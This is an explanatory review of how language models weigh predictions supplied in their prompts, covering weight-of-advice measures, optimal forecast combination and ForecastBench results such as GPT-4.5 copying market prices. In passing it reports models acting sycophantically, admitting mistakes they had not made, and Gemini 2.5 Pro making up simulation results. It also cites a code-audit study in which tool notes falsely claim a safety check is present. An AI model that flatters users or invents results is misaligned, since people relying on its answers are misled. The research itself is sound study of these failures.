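# How language models treat predictions supplied in their prompts

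## Giving a language model another predictor's numbers

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, often receives a task together with another predictor's answer to it. For example, a forecasting program may paste in a market price, or a hospital system may paste in a risk score. Such a number or label is a *supplied prediction*, and the model's answer without it is the model's *own estimate*. *Deference* is movement of the answer towards the supplied prediction, whether or not this is a good idea.

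Suppose someone asks a model how likely a central bank is to cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the model answers 40%. They then ask the same question but add to the prompt that the probability on a prediction market is 70%. People in such a market trade shares that pay 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a price of 70 cents can be read as a 70% probability because anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

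The model may copy the price and answer 70%. That is sensible if many people trade the market, the price is fresh and the model has no information that the traders lack, but it is a mistake if the price is stale. On ForecastBench, a running public test of forecasting by language models, the prices in the prompt are typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, calls copying them suboptimal for that reason, even though it scores well. A model also needs a better reason to depart from a price of 95% than from one of 55%, because *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models compete best with markets when the price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0 or 100%.

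Or the model may blend the two numbers and answer, say, 55%. This helps when both carry some information and their errors differ. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, fitted the best weighted mix of the system's forecasts and the market's on a set of heavily traded questions. The market was more accurate than the system, but the best mix still gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. Blending hurts when one number contains no information that the other lacks. If the 40% comes from last month's news and the traders have read that news too, averaging only moves the better number towards the worse one.

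The model may also ignore the price and stay at 40%. On a different set of questions, where the AIA system beat the market, the price added no useful signal, although the data fit any market weight from 0 to 0.58. Ignoring a supplied number is also right when the number is arbitrary, or when the person asking already has it and wants a second opinion. Otherwise, ignoring it wastes information. Giving a number more weight than its accuracy warrants is *over-reliance*, giving it less is *under-reliance*, and a system can do both on different questions.

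### Scoring a probability

One outcome can't show which response was best, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Forecasters therefore look at many questions. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

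Imagine ten questions like the one above, each with a market price of 70% and an own estimate of 40%. The mean Brier score then depends on how many of the events happen:

| Response | 7 of 10 happen | 5 of 10 happen | 4 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy (70%) | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.330 |
| Blend (55%) | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.263 |
| Ignore (40%) | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.240 |

Blending the model's own prediction with the market's is never the worst choice here, which is much of its appeal. But it does worse than copying the market when the market is right, and worse than ignoring the market when the model is right.

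A predictor can do well on Brier score and poorly on calibration, or the reverse. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything is calibrated if half the events happen, but the forecasts are useless. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranked 23 model variants and a market baseline. The market came third on Brier score, at 0.187, but nineteenth on calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same Brier score (0.188) and the smallest calibration error. Someone deciding how far a model should defer to a market may therefore need to check both the market's Brier score and whether events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

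### Where such prompts arise

Forecasting is the obvious setting for giving a language model another predictor's numbers. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, compared prompts with and without the market price on the day the question was written. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that can start from the market price, which its authors call the most powerful single input for market questions. When no market exists, the system can start from a historical frequency instead, such as 23% for one type of question about whether a count of conflict events will rise.

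In medicine, what a language model is asked to do with a supplied number varies widely. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) presents a system for suspected appendicitis in children. The language model turns a doctor's free-text notes into structured data, a conventional statistical model computes a risk score, and the language model then writes a report that must reproduce that score faithfully. A prompt from *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead describes a patient, states that the probability of disease "has been estimated to be" some figure, and asks for a yes-or-no decision. The prompt doesn't say who or what made the estimate. The figure is a reference probability in one version of the experiment and the model's own earlier estimate in another, but the wording is the same, so the model can't tell from the prompt how much to trust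 the figure.

Language models do the same range of jobs in lending. *CredWise* (2026) treats a credit-risk model's prediction as one part of a decision-support workflow. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) gives a language model a borrower's details and the credit model's output and asks it to explain the prediction, a task that provides little occasion to dispute that prediction.

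In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) had language models make their own diagnoses of faults in industrial equipment. Each model received a summary of sensor readings and the diagnosis of a *specialist model*, a predictor fitted to one task. The language models sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the specialist's wrong one, but in the main test they much more often kept a wrong diagnosis when the specialist's was right.

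Sometimes the number isn't meant as advice. Developers use language models to grade the output of other models, and they often send rejected work back for revision and a new grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with a short block of metadata giving the attempt number and the previous score. Agents that call software tools run into a similar problem with claims instead of scores. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), the model audits code for security holes while reading notes from an analysis program, and some of those notes contain false claims that a safety check is present.

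### What research on people supplies

Most of the vocabulary comes from experiments on humans. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described *anchoring* in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Anchoring in this sense is a pull towards a number that carries little or no information about the answer. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues adapted the design for 20 language models in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). A model in the role of a manager is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than, say, 87%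 of a budget to some purpose, and then chooses the allocation.

Unlike a wheel of fortune, an adviser usually knows something about the question. In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people move on average 39% of the way to the advice. This share is called the weight of advice. The usual benchmark is 50%, which is right when two estimators are about equally accurate and err independently. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice and 48% towards those who sounded good, a small adjustment for quality. Not knowing how accurate the adviser is doesn't fully explain why people underweight advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration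 of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), participants were told how accurate they and their artificial advisers were, and they still gave their own judgement too much weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* sets out one proposed explanation, which is that people have access to their own reasons but not to the adviser's.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out, following the psychologists Soll and Larrick, that a mean weight of 0.3 looks like steady blending but may come from a mixture of strategies. For example, the mean would be 0.3 if three people in ten copied the advice and seven ignored it. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to its cause. In the wheel experiment, a 55-point difference between anchors moved the median by 20 points, or 36% of the distance. Bailey and colleagues' 39% is a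 different measure, but the two figures are close even though one involved a number from an adviser and the other a number from a wheel.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and checking information. *Michael is better than Mehmet* uses a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that separates errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow a machine that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate.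 Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct human one. It is less clear how far this generalises. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or design-limited studies.

People underweight advice in one literature and over-rely on machines in another. The procedure may explain part of the difference. Advice experiments make people commit to a number just before they see the adviser's, which gives them something to defend. A language model usually receives the supplied prediction before it has answered anything, so its position is closer to that of someone using an automated aid. Liu and Gao draw this comparison directly, with the language model as the user of the tool in their set-up.

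### Four explanations for a copied number

There are at least four possible explanations when a model's answer matches a supplied prediction or comes close to it. Each is a claim about which changes to the prompt will change the answer, and none requires the model to have wishes or feelings.

The model may be treating the number as evidence from a source that may have more information, as a good forecaster would treat a liquid market's price. If this is right, the number's effect on the model's forecast should grow with the stated accuracy of the source and shrink when the model has strong evidence of its own. An implausible number should also have less effect than a plausible one.

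In *anchoring*, the number shifts the answer merely by being in the prompt. The answer typically moves only part of the way toward the number, and it should still move when the model is told plainly that the number is random.

A model may move toward a supplied number because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user at the cost of accuracy. Kim cites dialogue studies in which assistants adopted a user's stated preference and sometimes admitted mistakes they had not made. If this explanation is right, whose number it is should matter more than its track record. A user's hunch should influence the model more than an equally accurate figure from an anonymous tool, and that influence should weaken if the user expresses doubt about the number.

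If the model reads the task as a request to report the supplied number, as in the appendicitis system, its answers should be exact copies instead of partial shifts, and they should depend on how the prompt describes the job. The quality of the number should hardly affect them.

The table sets out what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for four changes to a prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Evidence | Anchoring | Pleasing the user | Reporting |
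|---|---|---|---|---|
| It states that the number is random | Pull disappears | Pull remains | Pull fades, unless the user still seems attached to the number | Copying continues if the task still reads as a request for the number |
| It describes the source as more accurate | Stronger pull | No change | Little change | No change |
| It attributes the number to the user, at equal accuracy | No change | No change | Stronger pull | Little change |
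| It asks clearly for a fresh estimate | Model still uses the number | Pull remains | Pull remains if the user's view is plain | Copying stops |

Real experiments rarely separate the four explanations cleanly. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their previous scores at random, so the scores carried no information about the work, and they call the resulting pull anchoring. But they did not tell the models that the scores were random. To a model that sees only the prompt, a previous score of 2 out of 5 looks like another grader's honest opinion, and marking a little lower is roughly what the evidence explanation predicts. Copying an accurate number is also ambiguous. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 tended to return ForecastBench's market prices almost unchanged, which fits both the evidence and reporting explanations. Distinguishing between them would require testing the model with prices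 that are visibly wrong.

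## How to measure deference and judge how much is right

Suppose a prompt contains a market price of 70% and the model answers 68%. The model may have deferred almost completely, or it might have given the same answer if the prompt had left out the price. To find out, researchers need to ask the same question several times under different conditions. To judge whether deferring was a good idea, they also need a record of how accurate the model and the market have been.

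### Three calls for every question

Kim sent each case to the model three times. The first request contained the evidence but no supplied prediction, so the answer was the model's own estimate. The second was a separate request with the same prompt and settings. The third added one sentence stating the supplied prediction and changed nothing else.

The first call only works if the model can't get the number some other way. A model with web search, for example, may find the market price itself. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a benchmark of 150 prediction-market questions, hid any search result that showed the market price for the question being forecast. *AIA Forecaster* blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

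The evidence also has to be the same in all three calls. If each call runs its own search, different web pages may change the answer, and researchers will wrongly attribute the change to the supplied number. Every two days, Tao and colleagues recorded the results from four commercial search services, which they then replayed to the models. Switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. They also reran the searches after the markets had settled, using date filters to exclude later pages. For up to 92% of questions, the results still practically revealed the outcome. Such leaks make the model's own estimate look better than it would be in real use, so the supplied number looks less useful than it is.

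The repeat call is useful because models don't always give the same answer twice. Kim points out that answers can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. This matters most when an experimenter looks only at cases that the model first got right, because random changes there can only lower accuracy. Suppose that 12% of these answers become wrong after bad advice, but 8% become wrong on a plain repeat. Then only 4 percentage points are due to the advice. Kim reports this difference as "retest-adjusted harmful switching".

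Random variation can also make a model seem to defer when it gives probabilities. If the model's own estimate happens to come out unusually low, its next answer will probably be higher, and if the supplied number is higher too, the model seems to have moved towards it. For example, if a model's answers vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and supplied numbers typically lie 10 points from its average answer, a model that ignored the numbers completely would seem to move 5²/(5² + 10²) = 20% of the way towards them. Using the repeat in place of the advised answer reveals the problem, because the repeat seems to move towards the supplied number even though the model gave it unaided. Averaging ten unaided calls to get the model's own estimate reduces the false movement to about 2%.

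Some experiments keep everything in one conversation instead. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then sent a second message with another model's answer. As a baseline, they replaced the first answer and the advice with "xx", so the second message contained no new information. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, still changed some of its answers. Across all types of advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% when they showed it. Leaving the first answer in the conversation therefore tests how a model defers when it can see its earlier answer. Most systems put the supplied number in the first message, so separate calls match them better.

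Separate calls have their own drawback, since a model's probabilities may be inconsistent across conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related events and checked whether they obeyed basic rules, such as that a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it contains. In separate conversations, the models broke most of the rules in more than half of the scenarios. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered everything in one conversation, it broke them in 10%. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence of deference, so an experimenter needs many questions.

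The third call should contain a correct prediction in some cases and an incorrect one in others. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always ignoring the prediction (if all are incorrect) or always copying it (if all are correct).

An experimenter can write these predictions or take them from a real predictor. Writing them lets the experimenter control which ones are wrong. But a real predictor makes the mistakes that will appear in use, possibly on the same cases that the model is likely to get wrong. Kim used both methods but did not compare their switching rates, because the wording and apparent authority of the source also differed. A single probability forecast is rarely just right or wrong, so the experimenter can instead shift a real forecast by a known amount, say from 70% to 90%, and measure how far the model's answer moves with it.

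### Weight of advice and other measures

The standard measure of movement is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − own estimate) / (supplied prediction − own estimate)

If a model's own estimate is 40%, the supplied prediction is 70% and the final answer is 68%, the weight of advice is 28/30, or about 0.93. A weight of 0 means the final answer equals the model's own estimate, and a weight of 1 means it equals the supplied prediction.

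*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to express this in terms of accuracy. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. If someone averages two independent estimates in proportion to their precision, a weight of w on the advice implies that they treat it as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. Here the ratio is 28/2 = 14. This gives a quick check on whether an amount of deference is plausible, since few markets are 14 times as precise as a competent forecaster with access to the same news.

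The ratio is unreliable when the model's own estimate and the supplied number are close. It is undefined when they are equal, and it comes to 3 if the model's own estimate is 69%, the supplied number is 70% and the final answer is 72%. It can also be negative, when the answer moves away from the advice. Some researchers take the absolute value and cap it at 1, but taking the absolute value hides movement in the wrong direction. If an answer goes from 40% to 30% after advice of 70%, the weight is −0.33, which becomes +0.33. Keeping the sign and fitting one weight to all the questions together is safer, because questions with a tiny gap between the two numbers then have little influence.

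For probabilities near 0 or 100%, the choice of scale matters a lot. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), stretch out the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 90%. In the example above, the weight of advice is 0.93 on both scales. But if the model's own estimate is 50%, the supplied number is 99% and the final answer is 90%, the weight is 0.82 in probabilities, which looks like heavy deference, and 0.48 in log-odds, which looks like an even split.

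An average weight can hide a mix of answers that copy the supplied number and answers that ignore it, as research on human advice-taking showed. Studies should therefore also report the *copy rate*, the share of final answers within a stated margin of the supplied number. An answer of 68% counts as a copy of 70% if the margin is 2 points but not if it is 1. Some matches happen by chance, so the natural baseline is the same rate for the repeat calls, where the model hasn't seen the number.

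The correlation between final answers and supplied predictions is easy to compute but can mislead, because a good model and a good market will agree on many questions even when neither forecast is based on the other. A high correlation also doesn't imply copying, since a model that always answered 10 points below the market would have a correlation of 1 and a copy rate of 0. The relevant measure is the rise in correlation from the unaided to the advised calls.

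For tasks with right and wrong labels, Kim counts two kinds of error. In a *harmful acceptance*, the model was right, the supplied label was wrong and the final answer is wrong. In a *missed correction*, the model was wrong, the supplied label was right and the final answer is still wrong. Imagine 100 cases:

| | Own estimate right | Own estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied label right | 55 | 25 |
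| Supplied label wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that the model misses 10 of 25 possible corrections and makes 3 harmful acceptances when given 10 wrong labels. The error rates, 40% and 30%, are much closer than the counts because the model had more chances to miss a correction than to accept a wrong label. Rates are better for comparing models, but the counts show how much each kind of error hurts this particular system.

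### The best weight on a supplied number

None of these measures shows how much deference is *right*. For that, suppose that both numbers estimate the same quantity y, and that neither is too high or too low on average. The own estimate is y + e₁ and the supplied prediction is y + e₂. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the final answer puts weight w on the supplied number, its error is (1 − w)e₁ + we₂, and the variance of that error is

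V(w) = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w* = (σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, gives the version for any number of forecasts and credits the economists Bates and Granger (1969).

Now suppose the model's own estimate has an error standard deviation of 0.2 and the supplied prediction has one of 0.1. If the errors are independent, c = 0 and the best weight on the supplied prediction is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If their correlation is 0.5, c = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the best weight is 0.03/0.03 = 1. The model should then copy the supplied prediction, even though its own estimate contains information. The table adds a case with a higher correlation.

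| Correlation of errors | Best weight on supplied number | Error (SD) at best weight | Error if copied | Error of simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.143 |

The weight of 1.33 means moving past the supplied number, away from the model's own estimate. At that correlation, the model's estimate tends to contain a larger version of the supplied number's error, so moving away from it cancels some of that error. I wouldn't expect anyone to exploit this reliably with a few hundred past questions.

 

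In practice someone has to estimate the weight, and mistakes in it reduce accuracy. The formula above implies that using w instead of w* raises the expected squared error by (w − w*)² times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than a simple average. Correlations are especially hard to estimate, and *Forecast combinations* reviews research showing that weights that ignore them tend to do better than weights that try to include them.

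A language model and a market that draw on the same news will probably make some of the same mistakes. Ignoring this positive correlation, as the shortcut does, gives too little weight to the better source. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the better source would get a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, but this raises the error only from 0.100 to 0.106.

### Fitting the weight to past outcomes

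We can't directly measure the error variances of two probability forecasts, because nobody observes an event's true probability. One can instead take questions with known outcomes and find the weight that would have given the lowest Brier score. The AIA team fitted its mixes this way and found a market weight of 0.67 on heavily traded markets but only 0.14 on ForecastBench's market questions. A weight that is right for one set of questions can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same forecasting system.

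A more basic limitation of averaging probabilities is that the result always lies between the two numbers. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows why this can be wrong. Two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads, and the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen one flip come up heads, so each says 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, so the right forecast is 3/4, which is higher than either expert's.

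The log-odds version allows for this:

log-odds(final) = a + b₁ × log-odds(own) + b₂ × log-odds(supplied)

Logistic regression on past outcomes gives the values of a, b₁ and b₂. The two weights don't have to add up to 1. In the coin example, they add up to about 1.6 with different flips and 1 with the same flip. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds more generally that the more information forecasters share, the less one should push their average towards 0 or 100%, and that sometimes one should pull it back towards the middle.

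A weight of advice above 1 can therefore be correct. Suppose an event had a 50% chance before any evidence, the model's own estimate is 70%, the supplied prediction is 75%, and the two rest on evidence that is independent given the outcome. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 3 = 7, so the correct final estimate is 87.5%, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 3.5.

A fitted weight can also show that a source adds nothing. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, combined bookmakers' odds with a statistical model of football results, using data from 7,220 Italian matches and log-odds weights that had to add up to 1. The statistical model picked the right result 53.4% of the time, close to the market's 54.8%, but its best weight when combined with the market was 0.000. A second model, based on shots on target, got a weight of 0.35 when combined with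 the first model and 0.000 when combined with the market. Both models contained information about the results, but the market price already included it. When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best value was −0.225, but the gain on later matches was too small to distinguish from zero. A forecaster with only these models would have been right to copy the market.

### Three comparison points

A system that combines two sources should at least beat the better one alone. In the table of 100 cases, the model gets 65 right by itself and the supplied labels are right 80 times. With 10 missed corrections, 3 harmful acceptances and no other changes, the combined system gets 77 right. That is 12 more than the model alone but 3 fewer than the labels alone, so the operator would do better to use the labels directly. Kim uses this comparison as the main test and finds that the combined answers fell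 short of the specialist's.

A simple average is the next comparison for numerical forecasts, because it needs no past data. Its Brier score always equals the mean of the two separate scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. For forecasts of 40% and 70%, that reduction is 0.3²/4 = 0.0225 whatever the outcome, so averaging beats picking one of the two at random. Averaging also beat a language model's choice in the AIA team's test, where the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and a model told to pick the best of ten scored 0.1191.

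The third comparison is a *selector oracle*, an imaginary judge that picks the correct source whenever at least one is correct. It would get 55 + 25 + 10 = 90 of the 100 cases right. The gap between its accuracy and the better source's accuracy is the share of cases where only the weaker source is right.

The oracle's score may be far better than even a smarter system could achieve. If a source that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions is paired with a coin flip, the oracle gets 90%, because the coin is right on half of the source's mistakes even though it contains no information. The problem is worse with probabilities. If an event has a true probability of 70%, no forecaster can expect a Brier score better than 0.21, but an oracle that picks whichever of 40% and 70% turns out closer to the outcome would expect 0.111. Kim therefore calls the oracle a descriptive bound and not a method.

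### Do models weigh evidence correctly?

Several experiments have compared models with these standards. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models text, an image or both, and asked for quantities such as the straight-line distance between the ends of a path through a maze. They then compared the answers models gave when they had both sources with an equally weighted average and with the best weighted average.

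GPT-5 Mini's error on the maze task was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range scores 1. If the errors are independent, the formula above puts more than 99% of the weight on the text, but the image still affected the model's answers when it had both. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average, apparently by combining the sources non-linearly. When comparing the lengths of two lines, many models gave blurred images less weight. Models can therefore adjust somewhat for reliability without being told to, but a model that is very accurate with one source can still give too much weight to a worse one.

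Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment is closer to the problem of supplied predictions, because the second message stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could test every combination of advice and accuracy on the same questions, with 2,000 questions per condition for Gemma 3 12B. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers, and used Bayes' rule to compute what that confidence should be after the advice.

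For instance, if the model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds on the model's answer fall from 3 to 3 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.29, or a probability of 56%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched much too readily. When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, which carries no information, it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%.

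On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.10 times as far after advice that agreed with it. Showing the model its first answer reduced how often it switched after opposing advice from 85.0% to 39.2%. Changing one line of the prompt can therefore make the same model appear to defer too much or too little. GPT-4o also overweighted opposing advice, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

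A model can also use new evidence so badly that its predictions get worse. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The second probability typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for the most consistent model and 50 for the least. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. In a separate test, the models saw market probabilities and had to bet according to their own estimates. Each model bet on the side its estimate favoured at most 79% of the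 time. Measuring deference in a system's stated probabilities may therefore be misleading if its output is a decision.

Much of this evidence comes from models that had to answer at once, without writing out intermediate reasoning. Filbry and colleagues tested how much that matters with ProteinWorld, a task in which a model reads a full description of eight invented protein classes, including all the relevant probabilities, and updates its probabilities after each of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it could reason but not run code.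 Once it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the ideal agent.

So current models can do the arithmetic. However, the ProteinWorld prompt contains every probability that the calculation needs, whereas a prompt with a market price seldom states how large the market's errors are or how they correlate with the model's. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) suggests that models don't make up for such gaps on their own. It tested how seven recent models' financial advice depends on a person's stated tolerance for risk, which is a noisy measure of their real attitude. In the survey data, only 47% of the variation in stated answers reflected real differences, and other facts about the person predicted 21% of the variation. A one-level change in the answer should therefore shift the estimated attitude by (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33 of a level. By this benchmark, models should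 have kept 33% of their full response to the answer, but five of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept 96 to 100%. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%. A stated attitude isn't another predictor's forecast, but in both cases the best-weight formula guards against treating a noisy number as if it were exact.

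## What models do with market prices and crowd forecasts

Most of the evidence on market prices comes from ForecastBench, which has run some models on the same questions with and without the price. A typical model forecasts much better with the price than without it, but its answers are usually less accurate than the price itself.

### How ForecastBench supplies prices

Every two weeks, ForecastBench poses 250 questions from four forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It calls these "market questions", although Metaculus has no trading and combines its users' forecasts. It also poses 250 "dataset questions", which have no market price and are about statistics such as share prices or the number of riots in a country.

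The benchmark's software chooses the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each price on that day. *ForecastBench* calls these prices "freeze values" and says the organisers needed the time to survey human forecasters. Models receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline, when the prices are about nine days old. The price is in the model's first prompt, whereas some experiments show a model the human median only after its first forecast.

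In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo's Brier score on market questions improved from 0.083 without the price to 0.051 with it. Its score on dataset questions was 0.175 both times, which is consistent with the price causing the improvement. Adding news articles to a prompt that already contained the price did not help. GPT-4o's score worsened from 0.039 to 0.050, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.075 to 0.082.

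However, the scoring method favored forecasts that copied the market price. Some questions were still open, and the benchmark compared forecasts on those questions with the platform's latest price instead of an outcome. An old price is usually close to a newer one, so copying it scores well even if the market turns out to be wrong. Scoring against prices is also why always answering 50% scored 0.16 on market questions. It would have scored 0.25 if every question had an outcome.

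By October 2025, ForecastBench had two main leaderboards. Models on the Baseline leaderboard get no market prices or outside tools. Models on the Tournament leaderboard get market prices, and teams may add web search, extra training or anything else that helps.

### GPT-4.5's copying

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best language model on the Tournament leaderboard's market questions, although it was eight months old and several newer models had joined. Bastani and colleagues, who run the benchmark at the Forecasting Research Institute, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the supplied prices. A high correlation doesn't prove copying, but the model also returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions (21%), and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

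Copying market prices scored well because the prices were accurate, but it made GPT-4.5 look like a better forecaster than it was. On dataset questions, which had no market price to copy, the best language model was OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.5's market score therefore doesn't show how well it would forecast questions that no market covers.

The copying also hid progress. The best models' Brier scores improved by about 0.015 a year on market questions with prices supplied and by 0.036 a year without prices, so the leaderboard shows less than half of the improvement. If a weak forecaster can score nearly as well as the market by copying its price, a stronger one has little room to do better.

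### What copying the price would score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known outcomes to calculate how much credit a forecaster should get for submitting the supplied price unchanged. It is a forum post by a pseudonymous author, but other people can check the analysis because it uses ForecastBench's public data and scoring code. The figures are for 11 August 2026.

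ForecastBench now reports scores on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score))

On the leaderboard, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Because forecasters answer different questions, it first adjusts for difficulty. On each market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. It then adds back the market's average error over all questions, which was 0.0769.

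A forecaster exactly as accurate as the due-date price therefore gets an adjusted Brier score of 0.0769, or an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and on 3,175 questions where both prices are known, its Brier score was 0.0076 higher. Copying it would give 0.0769 + 0.0076 = 0.0845, or an index of 70.93. A forecaster has to score above 70.93 to improve on the supplied price, at least on average.

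In the table, superforecasters are people with strong forecasting track records, 39 of whom answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024. Cassi is an AI forecasting system from the company Cassi AI.

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, no price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
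| Supplied price, copied | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, May 2026 version | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The two rows for ForecastBench's own models are medians from a paired test. The same models answered the same questions with and without the price, and having it improved the results in 29 of 30 runs. The models got about 85% of the improvement they would have gotten by copying the price, and missed the rest because they changed it. Their Brier score was 0.017 worse than the price's. If their changes contained no information, a loss of that size would correspond to moving the price by about 13 percentage points on a typical question.

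GPT-4.5 was therefore unusual. When ForecastBench's own models are given a market price, they more often give it too little weight than too much. A developer who read only about GPT-4.5 might tell a model to be more independent of the price, which would make most of these models forecast worse.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The test uses the market price on the due date, which was not in any prompt, although the post describes it as the price forecasters were shown. An entry that copied the supplied prices exactly would tend to lose this test too. The comparison with 70.93 is fairer and still favours copying, since 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard score at or below that figure.

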